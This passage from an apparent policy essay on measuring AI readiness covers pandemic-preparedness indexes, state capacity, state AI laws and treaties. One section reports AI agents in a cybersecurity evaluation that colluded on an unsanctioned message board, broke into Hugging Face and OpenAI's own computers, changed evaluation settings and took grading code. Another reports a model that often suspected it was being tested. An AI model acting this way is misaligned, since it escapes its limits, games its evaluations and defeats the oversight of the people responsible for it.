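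The order of the calculations probably matters too. Bollyky and colleagues first removed the influence of income from the outcomes, then looked for a link between preparedness and what was left. Since rich countries tend to be better prepared, the first step could have removed some of the effect of preparedness as well. Ledesma's group entered income and preparedness into the same regression, which avoids this problem, but their effects are hard to separate because the two rise together.

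Results also differ depending on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked major EU countries and the United Kingdom, where death records are comparatively good. The correlation between GHS scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, disappeared by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021. A study that ended in the first summer would have included the early deaths in well-connected countries that the virus reached first, but missed the worst waves in many others.

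Wealth biases the comparison in the opposite direction from age. Rich countries score higher and can also buy more vaccines and hospital care, so the index can look protective even if specific preparations do little. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using complete monthly death records from 59 countries instead of modelled estimates. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they separated advanced from emerging economies, the relationship weakened and in most years was not significant within either group. They conclude that the index works better as a marker of general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries. Splitting a small sample makes any real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparations are useless.

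The details support their reading, though. In the 2023 study, risk environment was the category most strongly related to deaths, and the only one whose relationship held under other estimates of excess deaths. It is also the category least specific to epidemics, and it resembles what Carlsmith calls backdrop capacity. On present evidence, countries with high GHS scores probably did have somewhat fewer deaths, but much of the difference may be due to other characteristics of those countries.

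### Capacity that leaders did not use

The United States had the highest score in the world, yet its age-adjusted mortality ranked 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to states pursuing different policies, early rules that delayed diagnostic testing, and mixed public messages. The index's makers had already replied to critics in April 2020 with *The US and COVID-19: Leading the World by GHS Index Score, Not by Response*. On this view, the index measures a country's resources and plans but cannot predict whether its leaders will use them.

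That defence is fair, and Bollyky's group accepts that neither score was designed to predict the outcome of a pandemic. But it also limits how much credit the index deserves when results are favourable. The GHS Index website presented the 2023 study as showing that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower mortality than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries, which is too little to support that claim.

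The GHS Index project team also studied whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information, to improve later editions. The 2021 edition has 37 indicators, up from 34. The United States again came first, with 75.9, but the questions changed, so this score is hard to compare with its published 2019 score.

A government's actions could matter more than the resources it already had. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) includes a separate analysis of 36 islands. Islands that kept their strictest border controls for more days had lower excess mortality, and the duration of these controls and income together explained about 58% of the variation. In non-island countries, the duration had no strong relationship with mortality. A government can quickly decide to close its borders, but this works best for islands.

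### Lessons for an index of AI readiness

The most transferable lesson is to test an indicator against outcomes, after checking whether the outcomes are comparable. Better reporting raises counts of AI incidents, as it raised counts of COVID-19 deaths. If countries with stronger AI regulators also report incidents more fully, a researcher who compared regulators' strength with raw incident counts might wrongly conclude that stronger regulators cause more incidents.

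An index should also measure how well governments use their policies and systems, not just whether they have them. Jain and colleagues note that the JEE focuses on whether these exist, and much less on how good they are or whether they can work at the speed and scale of a pandemic. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to give a government full marks for a law that lets it halt a dangerous deployment, without checking whether officials have ever used that power or how long they would take to use it.

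Exercises are one way to find out before a disaster, and Jain's group recommends them, but there is little direct evidence for them. In the 2023 study, the GHS Index's item on exercising response plans had no significant relationship with deaths. But that item mainly records whether exercises took place. A better indicator would measure their results, such as the hours between a simulated warning and a binding decision.

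An index should include trust too, but its weight should depend on the danger. Trust probably mattered in the pandemic because billions of people had to wear masks, stay at home or accept a vaccine, and they would have to do similar things in an AI-assisted epidemic. But stopping a developer from training an unsafe model requires the cooperation of a few companies and governments, and high trust among the general public may do little to secure it.

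The pandemic can't support more specific lessons, such as how many points of preparedness would prevent a given amount of harm from AI. The roughly 180 countries in the sample all faced the same virus, and many of the findings depend on its peculiarities, above all its danger to the old. If the JEE's success with familiar diseases did not extend to a new one, there is little reason to expect results from COVID-19 to extend to AI in any detail. Comparing countries in this way may also be impossible for AI. Most frontier developers are in a few places, harm from their systems can cross borders immediately, and if people everywhere lost control of AI, there would be no better-prepared survivors to study. Smaller and more frequent dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, give index makers a better chance to test their scores in time to correct them.

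## State capacity: whether governments can act in time

State capacity is a government's ability to make decisions, carry them out and enforce them. Most proposals for handling transformative AI depend on it, because officials have to examine the models, read incident reports and take offending companies to court. Political scientists have measured state capacity for decades, but mostly for governments as a whole. A state that collects taxes efficiently may still employ nobody who can test an advanced AI model, so judging readiness also requires AI-specific measures of state capacity.

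### How researchers score a government

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides state capacity into three dimensions. Extraction is the ability to raise revenue, coercion is the ability to keep order and defend the territory, and administration is the ability to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce. Nobody can observe capacity directly, so the paper treats it as a hidden variable and estimates it from 21 observable indicators, which are listed in Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset*.

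The state capacity dataset leaves out a state's effects on society, because a poor result may mean either that a government could not act or that it chose not to. A government with no AI law may have too few experts to write one, or it may have enough experts but not want a law, and these problems need different remedies. The dataset covers 177 countries, but only from 1960 to 2015, and Our World in Data (2026) still listed 2015 as its last year in July 2026.

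The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are more current. They cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024 and combine 35 sources, which record how households, firms and experts perceive each government. Of the six indicators, "government effectiveness" comes closest to state capacity. It covers public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of a government's decisions. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, treat each source as a noisy signal of the same hidden quantity:

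rating from source k = αₖ + βₖ × (g + εₖ)

Here g is the country's actual level of governance, αₖ and βₖ convert it to the source's own scale, and εₖ is the source's error. Sources whose errors vary less get more weight. If σₖ² is the variance of a source's error, the uncertainty of the combined estimate is:

standard error = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σₖ²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine sources rate a country and that σ is 1 for each, which makes the typical error as large as the typical difference between countries. The standard error is then 0.32, and the 90% margin of error is 1.64 times that, or 0.52, on a scale that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. Jiang and colleagues count a change between two years as significant only if the two intervals don't overlap. In this example, the score would have to move by more than twice the margin of error, or 1.04, which is about a fifth of the scale. The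 test is stricter than it needs to be and will miss some real changes, but it reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a trend.

Unlike legal checklists, perceptions are hard for a government to improve by passing a law it never applies. But ideology and recent events can influence them, and they are slow to reflect change. When a source publishes only every few years, the World Bank carries its last value forward. The World Bank warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

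The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to judge one part of state capacity, whether public officials follow the law and treat like cases alike. The scale runs from 0, where arbitrary treatment is rampant, to 4, where officials generally respect the law fully (Our World in Data, *Rigorous and impartial public administration*, 2026). The scores go back to 1789. V-Dem says that five or more experts typically rate each item, and it publishes an uncertainty interval with each estimate. An impartial agency can still be badly short of staff, but impartiality is important for AI because a regulator that favours a leader's friends will not restrain their companies.

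### Which changes are larger than the error

Until 2025, the World Bank's method fixed the world average at zero every year, so the indicators could not show whether governments in general were improving. The revised method lets the average move, and the Bank has recalculated the scores back to 1996. Jiang and colleagues find that average government effectiveness rose significantly until about 2016 and appears to have softened after 2020. The intervals around that average show how much it changes when a random tenth of economies is left out. They don't account for drift shared by all raters, such as a general loss of faith in government, so "significant" is a weaker claim here than usual.

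Most changes in individual countries are too small to distinguish from error. Between 2004 and 2024, estimated government effectiveness rose in 65.3% of economies. But across the six indicators, only about 7% of economies improved by more than the margins of error, and about 6% declined significantly. Significant declines were rarest in government effectiveness, at roughly 0.5%, or about one economy.

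The strongest worldwide improvement was in "regulatory quality", which the World Bank defines as the ability to make policies that promote private sector development. A government could score well on this measure by leaving AI developers unregulated, so the improvement isn't necessarily encouraging for AI.

Other indexes suggest a plateau. *The 2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (Berggruen Institute, 2026), which covers 145 countries, reports no consistent improvement in the quality of government since 2000. Champa Meuanglao's *Global Governance Report Highlights Future Shock Risks as Democratic Accountability Slips* (2026) says the average state capacity score went from 48 to 49, with scores rising in 56 countries and falling in 57. The Hertie School, a co-publisher of the index, notes that public goods improved in most countries over the same period. Governments thus delivered more without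 becoming measurably more capable, perhaps because they had more money and better technology.

Whether a country's administration is becoming more or less impartial depends on where its politics are heading. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) identifies 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, and administration became substantially less impartial in 21 of them. It became more impartial in 12 of the 18 countries that the report identifies as becoming more democratic. V-Dem counts a change only if it is at least 0.5 points and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap, so these shifts exceed measurement error. They don't show a world trend, because they leave out the 117 countries in neither group.

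The United States shows how quickly state capacity can change. The Lowy Institute's *Government effectiveness*, which uses World Bank scores from before the revision, placed the United States at the 88th percentile in 2023 and China at the 74th. Democracy News Alliance's *Governance study* (2026) reports that the Berggruen data, which also end in 2023, already showed American state capacity below its own historical level and below that of Northern Europe. V-Dem then recorded a significant fall in the impartiality of American administration between 2023 and 2025. More than 300,000 federal employees left the government during 2025, too late to be reflected in the Berggruen index or the World Bank's 2024 scores.

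AAP's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026) reports that Germany held 7th place in the 2026 Chandler Good Government Index, while France fell from 19th to 22nd and the United Kingdom dropped to 21st, its first time outside the top 20. The United States was 26th. Europe and North America declined more than any other region over the index's six years, despite recovering slightly in the latest year. A country can lose a place because others improved, so drops of one to three places are weak evidence that its government got worse. The regional decline deserves more attention because the region has most Western frontier AI developers and the best-known government AI institutes.

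### Measures that fit AI

For AI readiness, a government's ability to examine the most capable models is more informative than its overall performance. A natural measure is the share of new frontier models that a competent public body tests before release, with enough time and access to find serious faults. Supporting measures would include technical staff, budget, how many months it takes to fill a technical post, and what the law lets officials demand.

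The British institute began with much more money than the American one. In 2023 the United Kingdom gave £100 million to its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Because the British money was a start-up fund rather than an annual budget, the gap in annual spending was smaller than these sums suggest. In 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new names reflected a shift towards national security and, in the American case, towards helping industry.

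Founding budgets are poor evidence of present strength. An annual indicator should instead count the people who can design and run an evaluation. It should track departures as well as hires, since a programme that recruits 20 specialists while 25 leave has lost capacity. Pay matters too, because the companies being evaluated compete for the same people.

Both governments also built their institutes on voluntary agreements. A developer can let officials test a model early, but the institutes began with no legal power to require this or to stop a model's release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Voluntary early access is valuable, but a model that suspects it is being tested may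 behave differently once in use. Access should therefore be scored separately from how much the tests reveal.

Enforcement powers range from requesting information, to compelling it, to fining a company for withholding it, to halting a deployment. An index could record the strongest power a government has in law and, separately, the strongest it has used, since leaders may leave their powers unused, as some did in the pandemic.

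### Response lag and the three state laws

The response lag is the time from a known problem to a binding rule in force:

response lag = date the rule takes effect − date the problem became known

The end date is usually easy to find, but the start date takes judgement. For catastrophic risks from frontier AI, one reasonable choice is 30 May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. From then on, legislators had a public warning from the industry itself. The table applies this start date to the three American state laws.

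| Law | Main duties | Signed | In force | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | September 2025 | January 2026 | 31 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | December 2025 | January 2027 | 43 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits | July 2026 | January 2027 | 43 months, or at least 55 for the audits |

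At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Measuring from that date instead would shorten every lag by five months without changing their order.

Most of the delay came before anybody signed a law. In California, 28 of the 31 months passed before the governor signed SB 53, and the law took effect three months later. He had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, exactly a year before signing SB 53. New York took another year to prepare after its governor signed. A government that wants a shorter lag would still gain more from making political decisions faster than from cutting the preparation time after signing.

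MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold during a 31-month lag. Danger may not grow at the same rate, but a rule written for one year's models may apply to a very different technology by the time it takes effect.

A weak rule can also have the same lag as a strong one, so the contents of each rule need a separate score. California applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This spares small firms, but a company could develop a dangerous model before earning that much. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest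 company over the threshold. For a larger company, publicity or a lawsuit would probably do more harm than the fine.

Only the Illinois audits let an outsider regularly examine what happens inside the company. Illinois is the first state to require them of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the first audits won't arrive until 2028, so companies will report on themselves for at least a year. The obligations in the European Union's AI Act take effect in stages, which leaves a similar gap after enactment.

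### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and had supposedly isolated them from one another. The response to the break-in is a rough test of how fast institutions detect a failure, establish the facts and provide a remedy.

METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. On 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI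 account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Whatever alarms OpenAI had did not stop hundreds of agents from taking part. The message board was itself a warning sign, because isolated agents should have had no way to use one.

Fact-finding went better. METR published its investigation in August, within two months of the break-in, and reported how many agents had communicated and attacked. But METR is a private organisation and cannot compel a company to hand over evidence. An AI equivalent of an air-accident board, with a legal right to the logs, would not depend on the company's cooperation. A useful indicator for the next incident would be the number of days until someone outside the company has the full records.

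California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Four months is fast compared with a response lag of 31 months, largely because a lawsuit doesn't need a new statute. But a court must still decide who was at fault and what OpenAI has to change, and other developers may run similar evaluations in the meantime.

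The case also exposes a weakness in incident reporting. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly as an event that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and starts inside a cybersecurity evaluation does not clearly fit this definition, so lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the 15-day reporting period had begun. To help people learn from near misses on this scale, the rules should make them clearly reportable, as they are in aviation.

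### More laws, less stable support

On an optimistic reading, American law on frontier AI has grown from almost nothing to three state statutes in under a year. Each new statute went further than the last in at least one way. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, and Illinois added audits. Governments also have institutes that can test models before release, which none had before 2023. California's lawsuit suggests that a state can act on an AI incident even when the federal government does not.

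The pessimistic reading starts with federal policy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, he created an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By late November, he was telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). An institute that relies on voluntary agreements and annual budgets is vulnerable to each of these policy shifts.

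The two readings concern different parts of state capacity. Legal authority to require disclosure is growing, at least in three states, while the federal workforce and political support for using public power have become less reliable. The laws are harder to undo than an institute's budget, but enforcing them takes skilled people. Helmut Anheier, who leads the Berggruen index, told Democracy News Alliance that American expertise would "take time to rebuild". If AI moves as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, losing expertise may do more harm than delaying a statute, because training an experienced evaluator takes longer than passing a law, which a legislature can do in a week.

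### When a stronger state is the danger

A government strong enough to control AI developers may also be strong enough to abuse that control. Hanson and Sigman cite research by Albertus and Menaldo, who argue that coercive capacity especially undermines democratization because it helps rulers repress democratic movements. AI could strengthen this effect, because rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, and automated systems that follow every order would remove that check. A state with exclusive access to the most capable models would have a further advantage over its citizens.

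Hanson and Sigman separate capacity from what the sociologist Michael Mann called "despotic power", an elite's freedom to act without negotiating with the rest of society. Recent American data show why the two need separate scores. V-Dem's rating for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4, and its rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. The administration also fired inspectors general, who audit the government from within, at 17 or more agencies. The presidency thus became freer to act in the same year that the civil service lost hundreds of thousands of people, and an index that rewarded decisive leadership might have recorded that as a gain.

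This is an argument about which powers to build more than one for a weak state. A weak state can't protect its citizens from a reckless developer, and the courts and auditors that restrain the executive are part of a capable state. Hanson and Sigman find that the three dimensions of capacity tend to rise together across countries, so nobody should assume that administrative capacity can grow without coercive capacity growing too. But an AI evaluation office needs engineers and a right to information, not a police force. Duties to publish, report incidents and submit to outside audits give a government little that it could use against its opponents. A power to license every large model, or to take one over in an emergency, gives it much more, and should count towards readiness only where a court or legislature can overrule the officials who hold it.

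## International coordination: whether rivals can make and keep agreements

A government can regulate only the developers within its reach. If it slows them down while a rival's developers carry on, it may give up its lead without making the world much safer. International coordination is the ability of governments to agree on limits and keep to them. The hardest and most important case is the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models.

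### What a count of treaties leaves out

New multilateral treaties, which are open to many countries, are the easiest thing to count. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), as reported by E-International Relations, counted about 35 new treaties deposited with the United Nations in each decade from 1950 to 2000, but only 20 in the decade after that. They counted none from 2011 to 2013, which is too low, since governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and a convention on mercury in 2013. The decline still seems real. Buys (2014), in *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, found that the United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade, the fewest since the 1960s.

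Other counts from the same period rose. United Nations (2022) charts an increase in deposited treaties to 639, but this is a running total, which rises even when few treaties are added. The organisation's current list, *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), also includes terminated treaties, marked with an asterisk. Informal cooperation grew too. Over three decades, the number of intergovernmental bodies not based on a formal treaty rose from 27 to 72, and the number of networks linking government agencies rose from 25 to 141. Pauwelyn and colleagues argue that such arrangements are increasingly replacing treaties, so fewer treaties need not mean less cooperation.

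The counting rules also leave out some of the most important agreements. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) counts new treaties but not protocols to existing ones, so it would exclude the Montreal Protocol, probably the most successful environmental agreement ever made. It would also exclude any nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, because those have only two parties. No count distinguishes a treaty that changes behaviour from one that its members ignore. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) notes that the UN Human Rights Council passed a record number of resolutions in 2023, after a decade in which human rights protections had deteriorated in nearly every region.

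The time from adoption to entry into force is more informative, because until then a treaty generally binds nobody to its main terms.

| Agreement | Adopted or signed | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | October 1967 | 0.7 |
| New START (nuclear weapons) | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.8 |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1.3 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | May 2008 | August 2010 | 2.2 |
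| High Seas Treaty | June 2023 | January 2026 | 2.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | 3.0 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1982 | November 1994 | 11.9 |

Governments can clearly move fast when they want to, though these figures leave out the years of negotiation.

Withdrawals show which commitments survive when threats or governments change. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia moved to leave the convention that bans anti-personnel mines, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations. Compliance findings show whether the remaining members keep their commitments, provided someone is able to check.

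Crisis channels need a separate test because they are useless if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A good indicator would therefore record how many calls and test messages the other side answered, and how quickly.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

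The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for those countries. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Getting from a hypothesis to binding limits took 13 years, and reaching universal membership took another 22.

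Several features of the problem and the treaty helped. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Members could also tighten the cuts for existing chemicals without ratifying a new treaty.

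Cheating could also be detected, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The system worked, but it took about six years to notice the violation. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

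### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no body to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsoring governments, responded by expanding its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention entered into force. An index that scored countries on membership would have given the Soviet Union the top score throughout.

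Negotiators began work on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial secrets without reliably catching violators. The same objection applies to AI, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, just as the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Agreement has not become easier since. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already gives a legal basis for requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but that governments would struggle to reach a consensus even on stating this explicitly.

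The convention may still have done some good. Hardly any government now defends biological weapons openly, and a ban gives officials inside a country a reason to object. But such a norm offers little protection against a government willing to lie.

### How nuclear arms control was built and dismantled

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their most dangerous weapons while preparing for war with each other, so their treaties are the closest precedent for an AI agreement between rivals.

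- **1972:** The first agreements cap missile launchers and restrict missile defences.
- **1987:** The INF Treaty bans a whole class of ground-launched missiles.
- **1991:** The START treaty requires deep cuts in long-range weapons.
- **2002:** The United States leaves the treaty on missile defences.
- **2011:** New START enters into force.
- **2019:** The INF Treaty ends after the United States accuses Russia of violating it and withdraws.
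- **2023:** Russia suspends its participation in New START.
- **5 February 2026:** New START expires.

Arms control agreements helped the United States and Russia reduce their nuclear stockpiles dramatically after the Cold War (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). New START let each side deploy 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023 and the United States responded in kind. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. The limits therefore roughly held for three years after much of the verification had stopped, perhaps because both countries had planned their forces around them.

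In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister then said that his country would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Either government can abandon this arrangement at any time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry. It considers an increase that large highly unlikely, but the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks.

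Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China therefore has little reason to accept limits first. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

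During the Cold War, the two superpowers largely kept arms control separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to do so, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. An AI agreement could likewise collapse over disputes unrelated to AI.

### Whether the conditions for success hold for AI

Treaties often fail to achieve their aims, except in trade and finance, according to research by Hoffman and colleagues cited in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*. They identify enforcement as the main feature negotiators can add to make success more likely. Hoffman and Røttingen had earlier listed three requirements for treaties with social aims: members need a self-interested reason to take part, institutions must reward compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded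 groups must press for action.

*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* used these requirements to explain why a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers had so little effect. Four years after the World Health Organization adopted the code, most interviewees in four rich countries knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that had resulted from it. This is only one code in a field far from AI, but most AI agreements so far are also voluntary.

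Like the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, frontier AI models can be made by only a few companies. These companies depend on chips from a narrow supply chain, so an agreement among a handful of governments could cover most of the danger. But an AI agreement would be harder to reach and enforce. No company sells a safer substitute that does everything the restricted product does, and giving up an advance could mean giving up military strength and a great deal of money. Unlike those chemicals, a training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so governments would need other ways to detect cheating.

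Kravik concludes that the main obstacle to new treaties is that the great powers cannot agree. Smaller states can sometimes go ahead without them. When talks on cluster munitions stalled in a forum that worked by consensus, willing governments wrote their own convention outside it. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

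### The stag hunt

Carlsmith argues that rival AI developers may be in a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many people assume. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to stay does best by staying.

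In Carlsmith's example, a country believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, since winning means a lower risk and a world order it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that. So it can be stable for both sides to rush, and also for both to hold back.

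Whether the argument works depends on how much each side dreads the other's victory. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to a country, surviving after its own victory is worth 1, surviving after its rival's victory is worth v, and surviving when neither rushes is worth the average of 1 and v. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The expected values are then:

- both hold back: 0.9 × (1 + v)/2
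- the country rushes alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- the rival rushes alone: 0.4 × v
- both rush: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4v = 0.25 + 0.2v

The table shows how confident the country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

| Value of a rival's victory (v) | Both hold back | Country rushes alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 46% |
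| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | No level is enough |

In the last row, the country regards its rival's victory as no better than extinction, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the others, the right choice depends on what the country believes about its rival. Researchers could measure this belief by regularly and anonymously asking officials and advisers in both countries how likely the other side would be to keep to a limit if their own side did. Public statements are a poorer guide because they are partly bargaining. They also influence the outcome. Carlsmith warns that a government that announces its rival will surely defect may help make that true.

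A survey should also ask officials how large they think the danger is. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will want to rush whatever the rival does, and Carlsmith accepts that one such player can prevent cooperation. Misplaced trust can also leave a country worse off. With v at 0.5, a country that holds back while its rival rushes has an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.35 if it had also rushed. Raising a country's confidence in its rival is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is likely to hold back, so ways of checking compliance matter more than friendly meetings.

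### Summits, panels and reports

The AI summits have produced many promises but no limits that one government could enforce against another. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed the declaration on catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. About 60 countries signed a statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit, which suggests how far attention has moved from safety.

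The most useful product of the series may be the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Bletchley summit commissioned. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, but rivals who agree about the size of a danger are more likely to be in a stag hunt.

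The United Nations has set up something similar for all its members. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform governments but has no power to instruct them. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

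The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. It does not cover national defence, and China has not signed it, so it does little to restrain a race between rivals.

### The United States and China in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They achieved the most on AI in September, when the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to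 speed up work on military crisis communications.

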